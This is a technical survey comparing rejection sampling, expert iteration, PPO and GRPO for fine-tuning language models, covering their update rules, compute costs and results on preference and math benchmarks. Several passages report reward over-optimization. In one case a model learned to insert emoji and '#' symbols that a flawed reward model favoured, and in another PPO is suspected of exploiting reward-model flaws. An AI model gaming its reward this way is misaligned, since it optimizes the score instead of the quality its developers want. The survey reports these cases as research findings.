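# Rejection sampling and expert iteration compared with PPO for fine-tuning language models

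## How the methods learn from scored answers, and how their costs are counted

Rejection sampling, expert iteration and proximal policy optimization (PPO) all improve a language model by scoring its answers and training it on them. Rejection sampling and expert iteration keep the best answers and train the model to imitate them. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also learns from the bad answers. It makes answers that scored above expectation more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. PPO became known for its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chat assistants to give answers that people prefer. Imitating the best answers is much simpler to program and run, so researchers have been asking since 2023 whether PPO's benefits justify its added complexity.

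### What all the methods start from

These methods usually start with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given answers, often written by people. The resulting model is also called "SFT". The trainer adds a set of prompts and a scorer. The model writes complete answers, called rollouts, to the prompts, and the scorer gives each rollout a number.

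The scorer can be a reward model, a network that learns from preferences. A person, or a program simulating one, picks the better of two answers to a prompt x. Call the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻. Training then minimizes

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other. Or the scorer can be a verifier, a program that checks the final answer against the known correct one and returns 1 or 0.

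Strictly speaking, PPO-based RLHF uses a reward model trained on preferences. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages: SFT, reward model training, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Much of the later evidence is not RLHF in this sense, because it comes from mathematics problems scored by a verifier. The update rules are the same in both settings, but it is less clear whether the results carry over, because a reward model can be badly wrong about what people like, while a verifier's main error is accepting a correct number reached by bad reasoning.

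### Keeping the best answers

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use of a scorer. The model generates n answers to a prompt, the scorer ranks them, and the user gets the top one. This doesn't change the model, so it must generate n answers for every new prompt.

A related measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which amounts to best-of-n with a perfect judge. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 96 tries. Pass@k therefore counts problems the model can solve even if it rarely does. Greedy accuracy, the share of problems solved when the model gives its single most likely answer, measures how dependably it solves them.

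Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) puts the selected answers back into the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into steps: choose prompts, sample several answers to each, score them, keep the top ones, and fine-tune on those with the same loss as in SFT. That loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over the kept pairs of prompt and answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. Since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, lowering L raises the probability of each token in the kept answers. A rejected answer appears nowhere in the sum.

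The rule for keeping answers affects which prompts the model trains on. Keeping the best answer to each prompt includes every prompt, even those whose best answer is poor, while keeping the highest-scoring answers overall can leave some prompts out. With a verifier, the common rule is to keep every correct answer and delete duplicates, which skews the data towards easy problems. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems, 34 of which were hard for the model. Only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers came from the hard problems.

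Expert iteration is this procedure, usually repeated. The fine-tuned model writes a new set of answers, the scorer filters them, and training runs again.

### PPO and GRPO

PPO in RLHF maximizes the average, over prompts and sampled answers, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀, called the reference, is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty. On average it equals β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference's.

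The penalty is meant to limit over-optimization, in which the reward-model score keeps rising past some point while quality, as people would judge it, stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized against the small ones. The large model's score first rose and later fell, under both PPO and best-of-n. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.64 for four answers and 5.9 for a thousand. PPO reached a much larger KL divergence for a similar gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing how much two different methods have optimized.

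Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use "over-optimization" only for cases where true quality falls. They also find that the KL budget a reward model can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it, so doubling the budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

PPO also uses a critic, or value function, which is a second network trained to predict the reward an answer will get. In the simplest case, the advantage is the reward minus that prediction. PPO makes a token more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Training a good critic is awkward for language models because it must make a prediction at every token, but the score usually comes only at the end of the answer.

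The other part is the clipped ratio. PPO draws a batch of answers and makes several passes over it, so after the first update the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

With ε at 0.2, a typical value, there is no further gain from raising the probability of a token in a good answer once it has risen by 20%, or from lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once it has fallen by 20%. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed the rule for simulated robots and Atari games, where repeated updates on one batch without such a limit often ruined the model's performance.

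Most of the comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use a relative of PPO called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each advantage from the group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. Because GRPO has no critic, evidence about it applies to PPO only to the extent that PPO's critic does not affect the results.

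### One prompt, four answers

*DeepSeekMath* also compares the methods by writing each one's update as a sum over answers. Each answer contributes the direction of parameter change that would make it more likely, multiplied by a weight, and the methods differ in how they set that weight.

Suppose the model writes four answers to one prompt and a verifier scores them 1, 0, 0, 0. Suppose too that PPO's critic predicts 0.25. The example sets aside the KL penalty and clipping. (Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling anyway, because ρ is then exactly 1.)

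| Case | Rejection sampling | PPO, critic at 0.25 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right: the correct answer | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| One right: each wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| All four wrong: each answer | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| All four right: each answer | 1 | +0.75 | 0 |

The GRPO figures come from a group mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √3/4, or about 0.43. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that for right-or-wrong scores this standard deviation also sets the size of the whole update. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when they are all right or all wrong. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its weights are +0.75 and −0.25, the same as those of PPO with an accurate critic.

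When all four answers are wrong, rejection sampling with a verifier keeps none of them, and GRPO gets no signal from the rewards because they are all equal. PPO still lowers the probability of all four answers, until its critic learns to predict a reward of zero on such prompts. If rejection sampling uses a reward model instead of a verifier, it still trains the model on the highest-ranked of the four wrong answers.

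Groups are often unanimous, meaning that their answers are all right or all wrong. At a success rate of 25%, about 32% of groups of four are unanimous. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

Rejection sampling and PPO are more alike than the table suggests. In every row, the PPO weight is the rejection-sampling weight minus 0.25. Subtracting the same constant from every answer's weight only makes the update less noisy. The expected update stays the same, even when some weights become negative, provided the answers are sampled from the current model and the loss does not rescale them by length or by the number kept. Larger differences must come from noise, GRPO's division, the KL penalty, clipping, or answers sampled from an earlier version of the model.

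### How often the model resamples

Procedures called "expert iteration" vary widely in how fresh their training answers are. They use anywhere from one to hundreds of resampling rounds, in each of which the current model generates new answers. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any method that fine-tunes on high-scoring answers with the cross-entropy loss, including the single-round version in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulation of RLHF.

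Chaudhry's main RFT runs use one round, with all 192 answers per prompt drawn from the base model before training starts. A secondary run uses three rounds of 64. Havrilla and colleagues draw 96 answers per question in each round and stop when accuracy on held-out problems levels off. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) proposed reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) as an alternative to PPO. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that samples more often than the runs above, drawing four new answers to each of 1,024 prompts at the start of every training iteration.

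Comparing one-round RFT with GRPO thus changes two things at once, because GRPO uses wrong answers and also trains on answers from an up-to-date model. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO samples from a refreshed model 300 times.

Procedures also differ in which model they fine-tune each round. RAFT continues from the current model, while Havrilla and colleagues restart from the pretrained base model, so only the accumulated answers carry over.

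### Rollouts, steps, memory and time

"Efficient" can mean at least four things in this literature: few rollouts, few training steps, little memory, or little wall-clock time. Chaudhry gave RFT and GRPO the same number of rollouts on two sets of 100 prompts and counted the other three measures separately.

| Chaudhry's runs | Rollouts drawn | Rollouts trained on | Training tokens | Training steps |
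|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, easy prompts | 19,200 | 13,834 | 47.2 million | 6,920 |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 19,200 | 19,200 | 12.4 million | 300 |
| RFT, mixed prompts | 19,200 | 7,961 | 15.9 million | 1,992 |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 19,200 | 19,200 | 23.0 million | 300 |

GRPO takes far fewer training steps than RFT on both prompt sets. It uses fewer training tokens on the easy prompts but more on the mixed ones, because RFT discards wrong answers but makes several passes over the ones it keeps.

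Training steps are the least reliable measure of compute, because a step can include any amount of sampling. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) illustrates this with DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups whose answers all get the same score and samples more to replace them. DAPO looks fast when measured in training steps, but the paper's own method typically needed only 30% as many rollouts for comparable results. Generating text often takes most of the compute, so the number of rollouts is usually a better measure of the total.

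PPO's best-known weakness is its memory use. Classic RLHF with PPO commonly keeps four models in memory at once: the policy (the model in training), the reference model, the critic and the reward model. The critic is typically about as large as the policy and trains alongside it. Some setups need fewer models. GRPO removes the critic, a verifier replaces the reward model, and setting the KL penalty to zero makes the reference model unnecessary. Chaudhry's GRPO runs make all three changes.

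Removing the critic means generating more answers, because the baseline has to come from a group of answers to the same prompt instead. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses many more answers per prompt than PPO. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) timed several algorithms on models with 2.8 billion parameters, counting both generation and updates. PPO was slow and needed a lot of memory because it updates two networks. A critic-free method that compares answers to the same prompt was also slow when it generated four answers per prompt.

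Rejection sampling is easier to run mainly because sampling and training can happen separately. Dong and colleagues point out that generating answers, scoring them and fine-tuning can run as separate jobs with one model loaded at a time, so any machine that can handle SFT can handle RAFT. The sampling job can use software built for fast generation, and the stored answers can be reused in many training runs. Chaudhry used one set of answers for all the single-round RFT runs, whereas each GRPO run had to generate its own. Resampling at every step loses much of this convenience, because the run must keep switching between generation and training, and old answers become less useful as the model changes.

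## Comparisons scored by a reward model and judged on preference

Rejection sampling is easier to run than PPO, but that matters less if it produces worse models. Most requests to a chat assistant have no correct answer that a verifier can check. To compare the methods on these requests, researchers train a model with each method against the same reward model, then ask people or a stronger language model which answers they prefer. The results conflict. PPO clearly beat expert iteration in a 2023 study and lost badly to RAFT in a 2024 study, though the losing method was at a disadvantage in each.

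### AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulation of RLHF so that researchers could compare training methods without paying for human labels each time. They first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 demonstrations. The resulting SFT model generated pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, annotators picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. They then used that reward model to run PPO and expert iteration on 20,000 further instructions.

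The simulated annotators were 13 combinations of a prompt and an OpenAI model. For training, the simulator flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. To check the simulation, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers to label the same pairs, retrained the main methods on those labels, and had crowdworkers judge the results. Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%).

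The measure was the win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which the judge preferred the model's answer to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model. For methods that use labels, the lengths below are for models trained on human labels.

| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 624–683 |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% | 565 (n = 16), 680 (n = 128) |
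| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | 458 |
| SFT (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% | 278 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% | 371 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. With human judges, PPO leads expert iteration by 9.4 points, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. In simulation it leads by 4.9 points, about twice that error. Expert iteration's 1.4-point gain over SFT with human judges could easily be due to chance. These standard errors cover only the choice of test instructions, not variation between training runs.

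Expert iteration ran for only one round, training on the best of 16 answers from the SFT model to each instruction. It never trained on answers from the improved model, whereas PPO sampled new answers at every step. It also scored 3 to 5 points below best-of-n sampling, so training on the selected answers gave only part of the benefit of selecting answers at inference time.

Stale answers may not be the whole explanation. Dubois and colleagues also tried Quark, a method that draws new answers at every step and trains on the highest-scoring group. Its reward rose during training, but its simulated win rate was 35.6%, no better than SFT. Quark also differs from expert iteration in other ways, such as its KL penalty, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

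Answer length also complicates the comparison. Crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%, and PPO's answers were much longer than expert iteration's. But longer answers didn't always win, since fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair made answers a third longer and lowered the human win rate. Length probably explains some of PPO's lead, but the win rates aren't corrected for it, so it is hard to tell how much. It is also unclear whether the longer answers were more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the PPO model gave a much fuller answer than the SFT model but wrongly said that Otto von Bismarck was the city's mayor.

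In AlpacaFarm, expert iteration took longer than PPO, contrary to the usual claim that rejection sampling needs less compute. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, expert iteration took about four hours of sampling and up to an hour of fine-tuning, while PPO reached its best performance in under two hours. The number of rollouts explains most of the difference. Expert iteration sampled 16 answers to each of 20,000 instructions, or 320,000 rollouts. PPO drew 512 per step and peaked after 40 to 80 steps, or between 20,000 and 41,000 rollouts. However, the two hours don't include the time needed to find the peak. The full PPO run lasted 390 steps, and someone has to evaluate the checkpoints to know which one to keep.

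### RAFT against PPO

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) classifies training methods partly by whether they sample from the current model and whether they lower the probability of bad answers. PPO does both, while one-round expert iteration, as in AlpacaFarm, does neither. RAFT samples from the current model but doesn't lower the probability of bad answers, so comparing PPO with RAFT is a better way to measure what the bad answers contribute than comparing it with one-round expert iteration.

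Ahmadian and colleagues compared RAFT and PPO on TL;DR, a dataset for summarizing Reddit posts, and HH, a set of dialogues Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They trained Pythia 6.9B on both datasets and Llama 7B on HH. At every step, RAFT sampled k answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 1,000 test prompts against the datasets' reference answers.

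| Method | Answers per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

With four answers per prompt, RAFT beat PPO by 5.6, 12.9 and 31.3 points. It also had four times as many rollouts per step to choose from.

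The 31-point gap looks more like a failure of this PPO run than a property of PPO. The PPO-trained Llama model's answers on HH averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 62.4 for RAFT. It answered a question about why it hurts to stretch too hard with a single nine-word sentence. GPT-4 was told to pick the more helpful response, so answers this short were bound to do badly. PPO also got less tuning, with two learning rates tried compared with three for RAFT.

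The "vanilla policy gradient" row shows results for PPO with no clipping and with λ set to 1. λ controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions partway through an answer. At λ = 1, PPO uses the reward the answer actually received, minus the critic's prediction. Ahmadian and colleagues found that performance got steadily worse as λ fell below 1, and that removing clipping did no harm. On Llama, vanilla policy gradient scored 20 points higher than PPO. Both methods learn from bad answers, so most of PPO's deficit on Llama must have come from something other than learning from bad answers.

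AlpacaFarm's PPO already used λ = 1. It also initialized its critic from the reward model, which Dubois and colleagues found worked much better than starting from the SFT model. The version of PPO that won in 2023 was therefore quite different in practice from the one that lost in 2024.

Two papers that introduced sampling methods also reported wins over PPO, but their baselines have problems too. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on HH with RAFT, which chose the best of 32 answers. On 100 test prompts, human raters preferred RAFT to one PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. They preferred it to a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty by 44 to 32, with 24 ties, a difference that could be chance. RAFT updated all of the model's weights, but PPO ran out of memory that way and had to use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

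Dong and colleagues found RAFT faster than PPO, at 5 to 7 hours against 8.7 for the quickest PPO setting. This seems to contradict AlpacaFarm because the two papers use different endpoints for training time. Dong and colleagues timed each run until the reward levelled off, while the AlpacaFarm figure for PPO stops at the peak in win rate, which came early in training.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) tested a form of expert iteration on machine translation. ReST samples a large set of translations, then fine-tunes on it several times, each time keeping only translations that score above a higher threshold. On German-to-English translation, the supervised model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. One round of sampling with four rounds of filtering raised this to 77.8, and a second round of sampling raised it to 83.1. PPO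 reached only 71.6, although it used 24 million samples and the ReST model from the first round used 16 million.

A reward gain of only 0.7 suggests that PPO hardly learned the task. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's stayed the same. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that PPO was exploiting flaws in the reward model, although its reward rose little. Their human raters compared ReST only with the supervised model, not with PPO.

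### What the discarded answers add

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a cleaner comparison with RAFT than PPO is, because it samples the same way and has no critic. Unlike RAFT, it trains on all k answers, weighting each by its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to that prompt. If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO weights them 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3, while RAFT weights them 1, 0, 0 and 0.

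Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons with the same number of answers per prompt. Averaged over the three pairings of model and dataset, RLOO led by 61.3% to 56.1% with two answers and by 61.9% to 59.5% with four. The advantage is less certain with four answers because the lead was 4.7 points on TL;DR but only 1.6 and 0.8 on HH, and a test on 1,000 prompts can't reliably detect differences that small. In reward-model score, RLOO with two answers matched or beat RAFT with four, so it needed about half the rollouts.

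This is better evidence that bad answers are useful than anything in the PPO comparisons. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of negative weights, because RLOO also scales each update by how far apart the rewards are. With two answers, the weights are plus and minus the difference between the rewards. When the rewards are nearly equal, RLOO barely changes the model, but RAFT trains on the slightly higher-scoring answer as if it were far better.

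### Noisy and imperfect reward models

That difference matters when the scores are unreliable. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. At 3 and 5, RAFT's true reward dropped much more than RLOO's, which the weights may explain. Noise that averages to zero makes RLOO's updates more erratic but doesn't change the expected update. Enough noise makes RAFT's choice of "best" answer close to random, and a model learns nothing from training on random samples of its own output.

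Dong and colleagues reported the reverse for PPO. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 slowed PPO down and lowered its true reward, while RAFT was almost unaffected. The two results are compatible because in this test the noise was milder, RAFT was choosing from 32 answers, and PPO's critic had to learn from the noisy rewards, a problem RLOO doesn't have. They also ran the test without centring the rewards around zero, a step they say usually makes PPO more stable.

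A stronger KL penalty hurt RAFT more than RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia on HH with two answers per prompt and β at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and still drifted further from the starting model. RAFT subtracts the penalty from the reward before ranking the answers, so the penalty can change which answer ranks highest, but RAFT then trains on that answer with the same weight regardless of its penalty. RLOO can lower the probability of an answer that has drifted too far.

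Noise in the human labels also leaves the reward model with lasting errors that training can exploit. In AlpacaFarm, with human labels or noisy simulated ones, win rates rose and then fell as PPO trained for longer or best-of-n drew more answers, and the best n was about 16. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the noisy annotators with a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt, this over-optimization disappeared and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the result with people. Of the label-flipping rates they tried, 25% was the lowest that produced over-optimization. A comparison that uses one language model to supply clean labels may therefore favour whichever method raises the reward most.

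Imitating only the best answers doesn't prevent over-optimization either. Dong and colleagues trained with two small reward models and used a larger one, with 3 billion parameters, to stand in for true quality. Under both RAFT and PPO, the larger model's score rose and then fell. With the weakest reward model (124 million parameters), RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO but then lost much of the gain. Gulcehre and colleagues found a similar pattern in human ratings. A second round of sampling raised ReST's reward, but human ratings were highest after the first.

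RAFT makes such problems easier to find and fix. An early reward model in the same project wrongly gave higher scores to answers with emoji or the # symbol, and the language model soon began inserting them at random. Dong and colleagues noticed that the selected answers were becoming less diverse, and fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected answers before training.

### A wider benchmark from 2025

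*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent industry study, mostly by Google researchers, presented at the EMNLP conference. It compares seventeen algorithms by its own count, though its table of win rates has eighteen rows. Each algorithm got the same compute budget and a search over three settings, which took more than 3,500 training runs in total. All runs started from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and trained on TL;DR and HH. The win rates below are against the SFT model, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model.

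| Method | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| RSO | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Best-of-N cloning is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It beat PPO by 10 points on TL;DR summaries, where it came fifth of the eighteen and PPO came tenth. It trailed PPO by 1 point on HH dialogue, where it tied for ninth and PPO tied for sixth. The abstract lists best-of-N among the consistent top performers, but the HH result doesn't support that.

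RSO (rejection sampling optimization) beat PPO on both datasets, but it is harder to classify because descriptions of it differ. Spangher and colleagues say it discards the less-preferred answers and reinforces the best, whereas the originally published version uses rejection sampling to build pairs of better and worse answers and trains on both.

The three methods at the top of the table all learn from bad answers as well as good ones. GRPO and REINFORCE with baseline are policy-gradient methods, like PPO. DPO (direct preference optimization) raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. These results are consistent with RLOO outperforming RAFT, and suggest that PPO's weakness comes from components specific to it or from how it was tuned.

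The margins are imprecise, though. With 200 test prompts, the standard error of a difference between two methods is nearly 5 points. Cloning's 10-point lead on TL;DR is about twice that, and the gap on HH is negligible. No people rated the answers, and Spangher and colleagues report that the judge was 70% accurate. They also found that some models earned high rewards while repeating the same output. They varied PPO's learning rate, KL penalty weight and sampling temperature, but not λ.

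## Havrilla et al. 2024: expert iteration against PPO on math problems

Reward models and judges make mistakes, which makes the preference comparisons hard to interpret. Math problems largely avoid this, because a verifier can score the answers in both training and testing. Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO on such problems and found that expert iteration usually did a little better. They concluded that neither method explores much, and that both mainly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

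### Design and accuracy

Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO on Llama-2 7B and 13B, using problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and SVAMP, a set of simpler ones. By default, the reward came from a verifier. They ran both methods without prior SFT on both datasets, and on GSM8K they also ran them after SFT on worked solutions. Models without SFT started with two worked examples in the prompt.

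In each round of expert iteration, the researchers sampled 96 answers per question, combined the distinct correct ones with those from earlier rounds, and retrained the base model on the full set. Accuracy levelled off after two rounds with SFT and after four or five without it. PPO sampled answers in batches of 1,024, with four per question, and made four passes over each batch.

| Setting | Method | Greedy, 7B | Greedy, 13B | Pass@96, 7B | Pass@96, 13B |
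|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K after SFT | SFT alone | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| | Expert iteration | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| | PPO | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| | PPO with outcome model | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K without SFT | Prompted model | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| | Expert iteration | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| | PPO | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| SVAMP without SFT | Prompted model | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
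| | Expert iteration | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| | PPO | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The outcome model predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. PPO achieved its best result on GSM8K after SFT with this model.

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2 points. Expert iteration's 2-point lead over the best PPO variant and PPO's 1-point lead without SFT could both be due to chance. The paper and its appendix report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, so the variation between training runs is unknown. In a later workshop abstract, Havrilla and colleagues describe expert iteration as "consistently" the most accurate method, which is too strong for the GSM8K runs without SFT.

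The gaps of 14 and 18 points on SVAMP are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but they are mostly gaps in reliability. At 7B, PPO had slightly higher pass@96 than expert iteration despite its much lower greedy accuracy. Sampling temperature may be part of the reason. Without SFT, PPO often collapsed at high temperatures, so Havrilla and colleagues ran it at 0.2, which gives less varied answers than the 1.0 they used for expert iteration.

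### Other differences between the two methods

These results don't isolate the effect of learning from wrong answers, because the two methods also differed in how they trained the model. PPO used LoRA and, in the runs after SFT, continued from the SFT model. Expert iteration used the ordinary SFT recipe and restarted from the base model each round. Havrilla and colleagues found these restarts crucial to its performance, so a version that continued from the current model, as RAFT does, might not have beaten PPO.

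Poor tuning of PPO is less of a worry here than in some of the preference studies. The researchers adjusted PPO's critic, batch size, learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature. They also tried two ways of ordering the training problems by difficulty, but neither beat ordinary PPO. They tuned expert iteration much less, reusing the SFT hyperparameters and trying different sampling temperatures but always sampling 96 answers per question in the runs after SFT.

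One PPO variant trained on only the K highest-scoring of N answers to each question, which made its training data more like expert iteration's. Most settings of K and N did worse than training on every answer, and the best setting kept all four of four answers. This suggests that PPO benefits from low-scoring answers, even though it didn't beat expert iteration overall.

Havrilla and colleagues also tested return-conditioned reinforcement learning, which labels each step of a solution as good or bad, trains the model to imitate both kinds, and then prompts it for good ones. After SFT, this method reached 0.45 and 0.51 on GSM8K, below expert iteration. In a smaller test, it did worse with equal amounts of good and bad data (0.15) than with ten times as much good data as bad (0.18). This is only weak evidence against learning from mistakes, because the method trains the model to imitate bad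 answers that are labeled as bad, whereas PPO makes them less likely.

### How many samples each method needed

Havrilla et al. describe expert iteration as about as sample-efficient as PPO, but their figures support this only loosely. On GSM8K after SFT, PPO reached its best accuracy at around 60,000 rollouts, and they report that expert iteration used about ten times as many. Their stated settings imply a larger gap, since 96 answers to each of roughly 7,000 questions is 672,000 rollouts per round, or about 1.3 million over two rounds.

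Both methods still took about a day to train, because PPO's memory use forced it to generate answers more slowly and train in smaller batches. The 60,000 figure counts PPO's rollouts only up to its peak. The planned 4,000 updates would use about 256,000 rollouts, at 16 updates per batch of 1,024.

Expert iteration probably didn't need 96 answers per question. Without SFT, the researchers cut the number to 4 on GSM8K. Training then took more rounds but far fewer rollouts, and accuracy ended a few points lower. They report that this used about as many rollouts as PPO, which peaked at about 30,000. But one round of four answers per question uses 28,000, and their appendix allows for up to five rounds, or 140,000. The rollout counts therefore match only to within an order of magnitude, unless expert iteration got close to its final accuracy in the first round or two.

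The paper gives conflicting totals for the number of samples needed. The abstract says that expert iteration needs at most on the order of a million, the introduction says both methods need "only a few thousand", and the conclusion says about 60,000. The appendix rounds 5 × 4 × 7,000 up to a million, but the product is 140,000. With 96 answers per question, five rounds would take about 3.4 million samples. The 60,000 figure fits PPO after SFT, but the conclusion applies it to both methods, even without SFT.

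### Do the methods find new solutions?

Havrilla and colleagues argue that expert iteration, though simpler, keeps up with PPO because neither method explores far beyond what the model learned in pretraining and SFT. If the model can already find good answers easily, a more sophisticated algorithm has little to add. They point out that pass@96 stops rising early in training, that richer rewards hardly help, and that a short period of SFT gives similar pass@96.

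Havrilla et al. say that most models of the same size come within 3% of the best pass@96 on GSM8K after SFT. Their results are more spread out, ranging from 0.71 to 0.81 for the 7B models.

Richer rewards added little. After SFT, the outcome model raised PPO's greedy accuracy by 2 points at 7B and not at all at 13B, and it made no difference to expert iteration. Without SFT, it lowered both methods' scores by 3 points at both sizes. Partial credit for matching the steps of a reference solution lowered PPO's greedy accuracy by 1 point and its pass@96 by 4 to 6 points, probably because it encouraged the model to copy one way of solving each problem. However, these rewards may have guided training poorly, in which case their failure is weak evidence about exploration.

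The comparison with shorter SFT is more informative. Havrilla and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model for either two or four epochs (passes through the worked solutions), then ran PPO from each version.

| 7B model on GSM8K | Greedy accuracy | Pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, two epochs | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| SFT, four epochs | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| PPO after two epochs | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| PPO after four epochs | 0.44 | 0.77 |

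Extending SFT from two epochs to four raised greedy accuracy but lowered pass@96. It also made the model's answers less varied, as the average number of distinct correct solutions found in 96 tries at a training question fell from 3.7 to 2.9. PPO raised both greedy accuracy and pass@96, whether it started from the two-epoch or the four-epoch model. Havrilla and colleagues think this is because training on newly generated answers exposes the model to more varied solutions than a fixed dataset does.

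PPO and expert iteration each raised pass@96 by about 4 points over two epochs of SFT, and raised greedy accuracy by 7 and 12 points respectively. This fits the claim that training mostly improves reliability. But the 4-point gain is about two and a half times the standard error, so the models may also have found something new.

The runs without SFT fit the argument less well. In the results table, pass@96 for the 13B model on GSM8K rose from 0.27 to 0.83 under both methods. The paper's text instead gives 0.83 as the prompted model's score before training, which would strongly support the argument. The increase in the table may not reflect new reasoning ability, though. Before training, the 13B model had lower greedy accuracy than the 7B model, so it may have been failing to follow the expected answer format. Also, a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries will usually look unsolvable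 in a test of 96.

The variety of expert iteration's answers gives the argument some further support. The number of different sequences of calculations grew over the first two rounds and then levelled off or fell. By the fourth round, almost all of the 13B model's answers were worded differently, but most repeated calculations it had already found.

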